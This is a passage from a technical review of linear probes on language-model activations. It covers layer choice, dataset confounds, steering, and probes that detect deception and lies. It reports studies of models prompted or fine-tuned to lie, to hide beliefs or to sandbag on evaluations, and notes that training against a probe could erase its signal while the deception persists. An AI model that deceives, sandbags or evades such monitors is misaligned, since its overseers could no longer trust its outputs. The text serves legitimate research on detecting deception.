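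*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions* corrects the reported accuracy with less computation, because it uses only the predictions from ordinary cross-validation and trains no new models. It draws examples at random with replacement, finds the combination of layer and number of components that predicts the drawn examples best, and scores that combination on the examples left out. It repeats this a few hundred times and averages the scores. With 549 questions, each repetition leaves out about 202.

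The same draws could also show how uncertain the best layer is. If layer 18 is best in 30% of them and the best layer in the others varies from 12 to 24, the study should report that range. Nested cross-validation removes selection bias from the accuracy estimate but does not locate the peak more precisely, so it is still worth reporting a range, as Kazei does.

### How a fixed k distorts the layer curve

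A layer curve at fixed k depends on how readable the behaviour is at each layer and on how much of each layer's activations the reduction keeps. The second factor can change a great deal with depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* counted the principal components needed to explain half of the variance in the activations of words in ordinary sentences:

| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
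|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 | 1 | 118 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 | 240 | 35 |

With k = 16, the components given to a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B would retain less than half of the variance at the first layer, over 90% at the middle layer and between 50% and 70% at the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, they would retain less than half at all three layers.

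*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* shows that massive activations appear within a single layer rather than gradually, so the share of variance that 16 components cover can jump between neighbouring layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that massive activations on the first token are the main reason variance concentrates in the middle layers. Using only the last token reduces this effect, as does standardising the coordinates, but the layers still differ in how their coordinates are correlated.

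The curve of probe scores across layers can be badly wrong when the number of components, k, is chosen to keep a fixed share of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained probes to recognise the language of a text. The probes scored at least 0.96 at every layer when they used the full activations. When they used only the components that hold 98% of the variance, their scores fell to near chance in the middle layers of Qwen3, BLOOM and SmolLM3, but not in OPT or XGLM.

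At the layer where the measure of sharing between languages peaked, reaching 98% of the variance took two components in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Qwen3's middle layers still contained information about language, but mostly in the remaining 2% of the variance. Someone who saw only the curve measured after dimensionality reduction could conclude that the model merges its languages in the middle layers and separates them again later.

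A fixed k would cause less trouble in Qwen3, where the 98% rule keeps 2 components and k = 16 would add 14 more. A fixed k is more likely to fail at layers where the variance is spread over many directions and the direction that represents the behaviour accounts for relatively little of it. Switching from one rule to the other therefore changes which layers have distorted measurements.

### A grid of layers and components

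Running the probe at several values of k on every layer can separate the effect of the layer from the effect of k. A reasonable grid has all the layers as rows and k = 1, 4, 16, 64, 128 and the full activations as columns. Every cell should use the same folds, but the penalty should be tuned separately for each cell on the training data. Each cell should include the held-out score, the score with shuffled labels and the share of variance kept.

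The table shows part of such a grid with made-up AUROCs.

| Layer | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The last column is nearly flat, so the behaviour is already about as readable at layer 8 as at later layers. A study that used only k = 16 would report that it becomes readable between layers 8 and 14, because its rank among the directions of variance changes with depth. The behaviour accounts for more of the variation at layer 20, which is still a finding about the model, but it does not mean that the information becomes available there.

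If the last column also rose from 0.68 to 0.88, the gain would come from better readability. If the score were higher at k = 64 than on the full activations, the likely cause would be overfitting at full dimension, and more examples or a stronger penalty should narrow the gap. A useful summary for each layer is the smallest k whose score is within one standard error of the full score.

Showing the full grid of layers and component counts introduces no selection bias because no cell is selected, but quoting the highest cell as the probe's accuracy does. The quoted accuracy should come from nested cross-validation instead.

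When the reduction uses the labels, the outcome depends less on variance. Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds directions that have high covariance with the labels. The score still depended on k, peaking at between 2 and 8 dimensions in each of their models. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32. They attribute the fall to directions that carry no information about correctness. Overfitting in the reduction probably contributes too, because later directions fit whatever earlier ones left unexplained in the training labels, including noise.

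### Choosing the best layer on validation data

The most common rule is to use the layer with the highest score on validation data or in cross-validation on the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, keeping both members of each contrast pair in the same fold. It searches with difference-of-means probes because they are quick to compute. The choice of layer cannot inflate the evaluation scores because it uses only training data.

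This rule can still select a layer that works poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. It selected a layer near the middle for most of the probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two of them. One of these two was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The instruction is easy to detect, so the validation AUROC was probably near its maximum at many layers, and the rule then favours the earliest.

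The researchers instead chose layers for these two probes by their performance on a separate set of role-playing responses, and selected layers 22 and 36. They tested all the probes on a mix of answers from personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and correct answers from the default assistant. The instruction probe reached an AUROC of 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22.

Choosing a better layer cannot correct a probe trained on the wrong distinction. The improvement disappeared on a harder version of the test, where the correct and incorrect answers both followed the same persona prompt. The AUROC was 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22. On the original test, the AUROC of the other probe, built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", fell from 0.470 at layer 5 to 0.196 at layer 36.

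Choosing the layer on a second dataset is sensible when the probe has to work on new kinds of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* similarly ranks layers by their average AUROC across domains. Scores on the data used to choose the layer are no longer an unbiased test of transfer, so the final evaluation needs data from another source. When several layers tie, one from the middle of the plateau is a safer choice than the earliest.

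### Reusing a relative depth

Another rule is to reuse a depth that worked in an earlier study, expressed as a fraction of the number of layers. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is often used as a reference point. The study read layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, or 27.5% of the way through. It trained probes on contrasting instructions or on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested whether they could detect more realistic deception, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

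The probe trained by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on their evaluation datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

In August 2026, a forum author reused the 27.5% depth in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The small models processed only responses written by the 70B model. The author averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic probe on the averages. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over 30 tests on a different dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.468.

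Probes trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance did worst, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across the five models. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance does not explain why the AUROCs were below 0.5. Reversing the sign of the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do this requires labels from the underperformance dataset.

The test used only one layer per model, so it cannot show whether the layer caused the reversal, though there is some reason to suspect it did. The rule gives about layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the AUROC was 0.157. Yoo and Skapars also trained on role-playing and tested on underperformance with the same model, but they used layer 15 and reached 0.606. However, they also standardised the activations and used different labels, and Kumar found that moving to a better-matched layer did not improve transfer.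 Determining whether the layer was responsible would require testing all layers with everything else unchanged.

The same fractional depth may also correspond to different stages of processing in different models. In a model with 16 layers, 27.5% is about layer 4, so only four attention layers have gathered information from earlier tokens, compared with 22 in the 70B model. A fixed depth avoids selection bias, as long as the researcher chooses it using other data and does not change it after seeing the results.

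### Using a middle layer

The main support for using a middle layer comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). They tested each layer's activations as general-purpose text representations on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

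When the best of many intermediate layers is compared with the last layer, selection would produce a small advantage even if all layers were equal. But selection is unlikely to explain gains as large as 16%, or curves that peak near the middle after averaging over 32 tasks.

Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the activations spread over different directions, using the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

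where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between activations, divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. H is low when a few directions dominate. In models trained to predict the next token, it dips in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard noise while keeping the important content. They found the same dip, and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers, in an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture. Accuracy kept rising to the last layer in four image models trained in other ways.

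*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* argues that massive activations on the first token cause most of the dip in entropy. If so, low entropy is weak evidence that the middle layers filter out noise. The finding that these layers give good representations does not depend on the noise-filtering explanation.

A middle layer is a reasonable default for properties of a text's content, and it works fairly well for the eight newer models in Cho and colleagues' study. It is riskier for behaviours closely tied to the next word, such as refusal in Kazei's study, where the middle layer falls just outside the range of near-best layers.

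### Combining several layers

A researcher can avoid choosing a single layer by combining several. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses activations from six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of a model's depth. It trains a separate linear probe at each layer, after dividing the activations by their typical length at that layer so that the scales match. These layers cover most of the depths at which other studies have found a peak, although they would miss one at layer 4 of 42.

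Training the probes separately keeps each one small. Joining six activations of 2,048 numbers into one vector would give a single probe 12,288 weights to fit, which makes overfitting more likely with a few hundred examples. However, when separate probes are averaged, layers where the behaviour is hard to read add noise to the combined score. Weighting the layers by their validation scores reduces that noise, but these weights must also be set using only the training folds.

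## What a probe may be reading instead of the behaviour

Choosing the layer, components and penalty carefully gives a fair estimate of how well a probe predicts its labels. But a probe with high accuracy may still be reading something that only correlates with the behaviour in the dataset, such as the topic or format of the prompts. Even if it reads the behaviour itself, the model may not use that signal to produce its answer.

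### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

The first problem can produce a perfect score. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation) differently, using 250 problems of each kind from an existing benchmark.

| Kind of reasoning | Benchmark | Problems | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
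|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI | Which hypothesis explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

All the problems used one prompt template, and a logistic probe with C = 1 read the last token. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% in five-fold cross-validation at layer 32 of 40. None of 5,000 label shuffles matched that accuracy.

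Because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, "deductive" and "from LogiQA" are two names for the same label. Sahoo and colleagues ran four checks on what the probe was reading:

1. **Dataset.** A probe for the dataset also scored 100%. It had to, because the two sets of labels are identical.
2. **Number of options.** A classifier that saw only the number of answer options scored 33.3%. They describe this as partial separation, but it is what guessing gives. The number of options identifies every abduction problem, so the score should have been about 67%, and something probably went wrong in this check.
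3. **Four-option problems only.** The probe still separated deduction from induction almost perfectly, so it had other cues, such as vocabulary and topic.
4. **Regression.** They predicted each activation from its dataset, number of options and response length, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5%.

The fourth check can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation, although format and topic may well explain it. The check subtracts the best prediction of each activation from its dataset, which is roughly the dataset's average activation, so all three classes end up with nearly the same mean. For two classes, the gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, so if the means are equal, zero weights are optimal and the probe learns nothing. The probe would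 therefore have fallen to about chance even if the activations did represent the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and they leave a version without the dataset label to future work.

In the first of two further checks on the model's behaviour, its written reasoning was matched to descriptions of the three kinds, and 42.5% of the matches were correct. The paper takes this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but with hundreds of problems, the result is too far above the 33.3% expected by chance to be a coincidence.

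In the second, they added the direction from one kind's average activation to another's to the model's activations while it retried problems it had got wrong. The model solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so p = 6/21 = 0.286. With at most 15 problems, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

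The study leaves open whether Qwen3-14B represents the three kinds of reasoning separately. It shows that a probe's perfect score is no evidence of separate representations when each class comes from a different dataset.

### Why another layer or another k does not help

A permutation test misses this kind of confound because shuffling breaks the labels' link to format as well as their link to reasoning. Changing the layer or the number of components doesn't reveal it either if the kind of reasoning and the dataset always coincide, because every probe then predicts both with the same accuracy.

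A partial confound is harder to notice. Suppose the format agrees with the label in 90% of examples and a probe can read it perfectly at layer 6, while probes read the behaviour best at layer 20, with 85% accuracy. A probe that reads only the format scores 90% at layer 6, so choosing the layer with the highest score could select the best layer for reading the format. Nested cross-validation would also give 90%, because the format agrees with the label equally often in the outer folds.

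The two probes differ most on the examples where the format and the label disagree, all of which the format probe gets wrong. A dataset of 500 would have about 50 such examples, enough to reveal the problem if the researcher reports accuracy on them separately. When the confound is complete, as with the three reasoning datasets, there are no such examples, and the researcher needs new data to tell the two probes apart.

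### What does help

The most direct remedy is to give all the classes the same format. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which deductive, inductive and abductive problems have the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. They also suggest probing for subtypes within one benchmark, such as LogiQA.

*When role playing do models believe what they say* studies models that play historical figures. It compares false statements that people of the figure's era believed with false statements on the same topics that those people did not believe. A probe therefore cannot separate the two groups by topic or by present-day truth.

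Baselines that use only the prompt, like Kazei's, are easier to run. A classifier given only word counts would probably distinguish logic passages from science questions almost perfectly, which would have shown that the 100% result required no representation of reasoning. However, even if a text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be using different cues. The activations are computed from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could match any probe on properties of the prompt.

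Testing on data from another source is the strictest of these checks. The reasoning probe could have been tested on deduction problems from FOLIO and abduction problems from AbductionRules, two other benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues mention. A sharp fall in performance would suggest that the probe had learned to recognise the original datasets. Kumar's deception probes failed similarly on new writing styles, and Yoo and Skapars's failed on new kinds of deception. Success would be convincing only if the cue no longer correlated with the label in the new data. For instance, if deduction problems had longer passages than abduction problems in both the original and the new data, a probe that relied on length would also succeed.

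### The wording of the training instructions

Probes for deception often use a matched design called instruction pairs, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for one of their probes. Each factual statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so the two classes differ only in the instruction. The researcher discards the statement's last five tokens, so the probe mostly reads activations from before the statement has become true or false.

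The choice of instruction matters a great deal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, layers, sets of facts and choices of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained, and repeated the experiment on a second model.

| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
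| Wording of the instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options the researchers compared. In Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all near or past the model's midpoint. Including early layers would probably have raised the layer's share, since von Klinski and colleagues found a large difference between layers 4 and 22 for an instruction-pair probe. The instruction pairs varied much more than the layers did. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs with a language model's help, and seven were controls about things other than deception, such as jokes and privacy. If the experiment included these controls, they would have raised the wording's share.

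Wording matters even among prompt pairs that are all about deception. In Gemma, the standard pair ("Pretend you are an honest person" or "a deceptive person") had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though this is somewhat too high because the choice used the test results. On one dataset, where the model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, the standard pair scored 0.374 and a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

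Chance does not explain all of the gain from matching. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 pairs on one half of a dataset, that pair was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a pair chosen at random.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, because the wording of the instructions matters much more than the facts. A simpler explanation fits equally well. Each probe learns to tell two instructions apart, so new instructions change what its labels mean, while new facts do not. The false alarms are a reason to doubt that the probe's direction tracks intent in real conversations. The standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer about the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe classifies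 the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, but it may have responded only to the role.

Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The classes in those nine datasets are therefore easy to separate, but the probes may have used cues specific to each dataset, as in the reasoning study.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most tests of deception probes use models that lie because a prompt tells them to or gives them a reason to. A more worrying case is a model that has learned during training to hide something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared four lie detectors on both:

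- **Instruction-pair probe:** trained as described above and averaged over the tokens of the response.
- **Follow-up probe:** reads the activation at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied in its last message.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions asked after the response.
- **Judge:** a second language model that reads the written reasoning and the answer.

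The prompted lies were elicited with trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

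The trained lies come from 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours, made by fine-tuning two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. In one type, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another type deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

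| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

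Part of the fall comes from the threshold, which was set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The instruction-pair probe is barely better than chance at that threshold, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because the probes were tuned by searching over layers, classifiers and penalties, although that search used prompted lies.

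The drop could be due to the fine-tuning or to the kind of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave models without the fine-tuning a prompt describing the secret about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The first two may do so badly partly because the honest and dishonest answers came from questions in the same format, such as whether the model knows the user's hair colour or the user's gender. A cue like an instruction to lie could therefore not help tell the answers apart.

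Some labels may also be wrong, because a model fine-tuned to say something false is not lying if it has come to believe it or has only learned a fixed response. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also tested some of their own models on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. Of the gender models, one Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the other in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of questions. Any such check is itself a kind of lie detection, so it tends to select lies that are detectable in some way.

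They also corrected an earlier result, in which the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues appeared to catch at least 95% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe averages scores over a response. With the threshold set on those averages, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive responses. The error does not affect the AUROC.

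### Adding and removing a direction

Whether the model uses what a probe reads requires a different kind of test, in which the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and measures the effect on its output. If v is the probe's direction in the original space, scaled to length 1, there are two basic changes:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (v·h)v

α sets the size of the push. Removing v = (0.6, 0.8) from h = (2, 3) subtracts 3.6v and leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which has no component along v. After v is removed from every activation, a probe with direction v gives every example the same score. If activations normally lie far from zero along v, it is better to set that component to its average than to zero, because zero would itself be an unusual value.

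If adding the direction v changes the behaviour, later layers respond to v, as in Kazei's experiments with refusal, but the model might still rely on something else without the intervention. If removing v changes the behaviour, the model was probably using it, provided that removing random directions has less effect. If removing v changes nothing, either the model does not use v or it has the same information elsewhere, as Jiang's parity model does.

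Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which direction to test. Kazei's refusal probes were about equally accurate with and without normalisation, but they had very different effects on the model.

### Detecting wrong answers without correcting them

Roy and colleagues tested whether the direction that predicts wrong answers to trivia questions can also correct them. They computed the difference between the average PCA-reduced activations for correct and incorrect answers, then converted it back to the original space. They added it at the best layer for each of their seven models, at the last position before the answer, with six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. Using the final layer or a different way of sampling the answer did not help.

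This test is demanding because an answer counted as corrected only if it matched the right one, so a model that began to express uncertainty would have scored zero. A direction averaged over hundreds of questions might represent uncertainty, but it probably cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Rana's interventions corrected most wrong answers because they used a separate direction for each answer, which in effect gave the model the answer.

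A rate of exactly zero is also surprising, because even random changes corrected a few answers in Rana's experiments, and sampling an answer again should occasionally produce the right one by luck. The intervention may have been too weak to change many answers, or the code may have had a fault. Counting how many answers changed at all, with random directions for comparison, would help distinguish these explanations. Roy and colleagues say that a change at one position and one layer may be badly calibrated, and that interventions at several positions might work.

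They also compared the probes with a simpler detector, the average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. This did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap in their results table is for Pythia-6.9B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.660 and the model's confidence had 0.761. (The abstract gives a larger gap, 0.157.)

Their case for the probe is that it can flag a question before the model has written anything, while confidence in a full answer is available only afterwards. Before the answer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66 in the four largest models. However, the model's probabilities for its first word are available at the same moment, so the probe should be compared with those. The probe's AUROC was significantly higher before the answer than four tokens later in only two of the seven models. Neither difference remained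 significant after correcting for the number of tests, because the smallest p-value was 0.012 and the corrected threshold was about 0.007.

### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

A persona can change both a probe's reading and the model's answer without the first change causing the second. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (November 2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The readings of truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false, also moved towards "true" on these falsehoods.

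The persona does not seem to change the answer mainly by changing what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect fell by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised agreement from 5% to 65%, for example, even a 13% reduction would leave it at about 57%.

A truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on it. Ghosh concludes that the persona acts mainly through some other feature at that position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

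Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Information about truth could survive in directions the probes did not find, as with Jiang's parity model. The result is still stronger evidence than the failure to correct trivia answers, because the persona has a large effect on the models and so there was plenty for the removal to undo.

### When a signal that is not causal is enough

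Defenders of probes can reply that a probe can detect a behaviour without reading a signal that causes it. A detector only needs scores that are usually higher when the behaviour is present, whether or not the model relies on the same signal. Roy and colleagues suggest using their probe this way before a system writes anything, to make it look up a source or decline to answer.

A probe that reads a correlated signal can still be useful if the signal tracks the behaviour as reliably in use as in testing, and if the consequences of a flag allow for mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 73% of them and flags 1% of honest responses will flag 73 deceptive responses and 99 honest ones. That is useful if a person or a second system reviews the flagged responses. If users then start asking for fiction and the false alarm rate rises to 10%, the same probe will flag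 990 honest responses along with the 73 deceptive ones, because the signal is no longer as closely tied to deception.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on their persona. A probe trained on the default assistant persona may therefore get worse as a model moves away from it, which is also when monitoring might matter most.

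The reply is weakest when something acts to remove the signal. If a developer trains a model until the probe stops flagging it, the model can lose a signal that its deception doesn't depend on and go on deceiving. A signal that the behaviour does depend on would be harder to remove, because the model would have to produce the behaviour another way.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that need different amounts of evidence. The weak hope is that a detector can help auditors as one tool among several, for which its signal only needs to correlate with misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. They did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, and doing so would probably have lowered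 the scores further.
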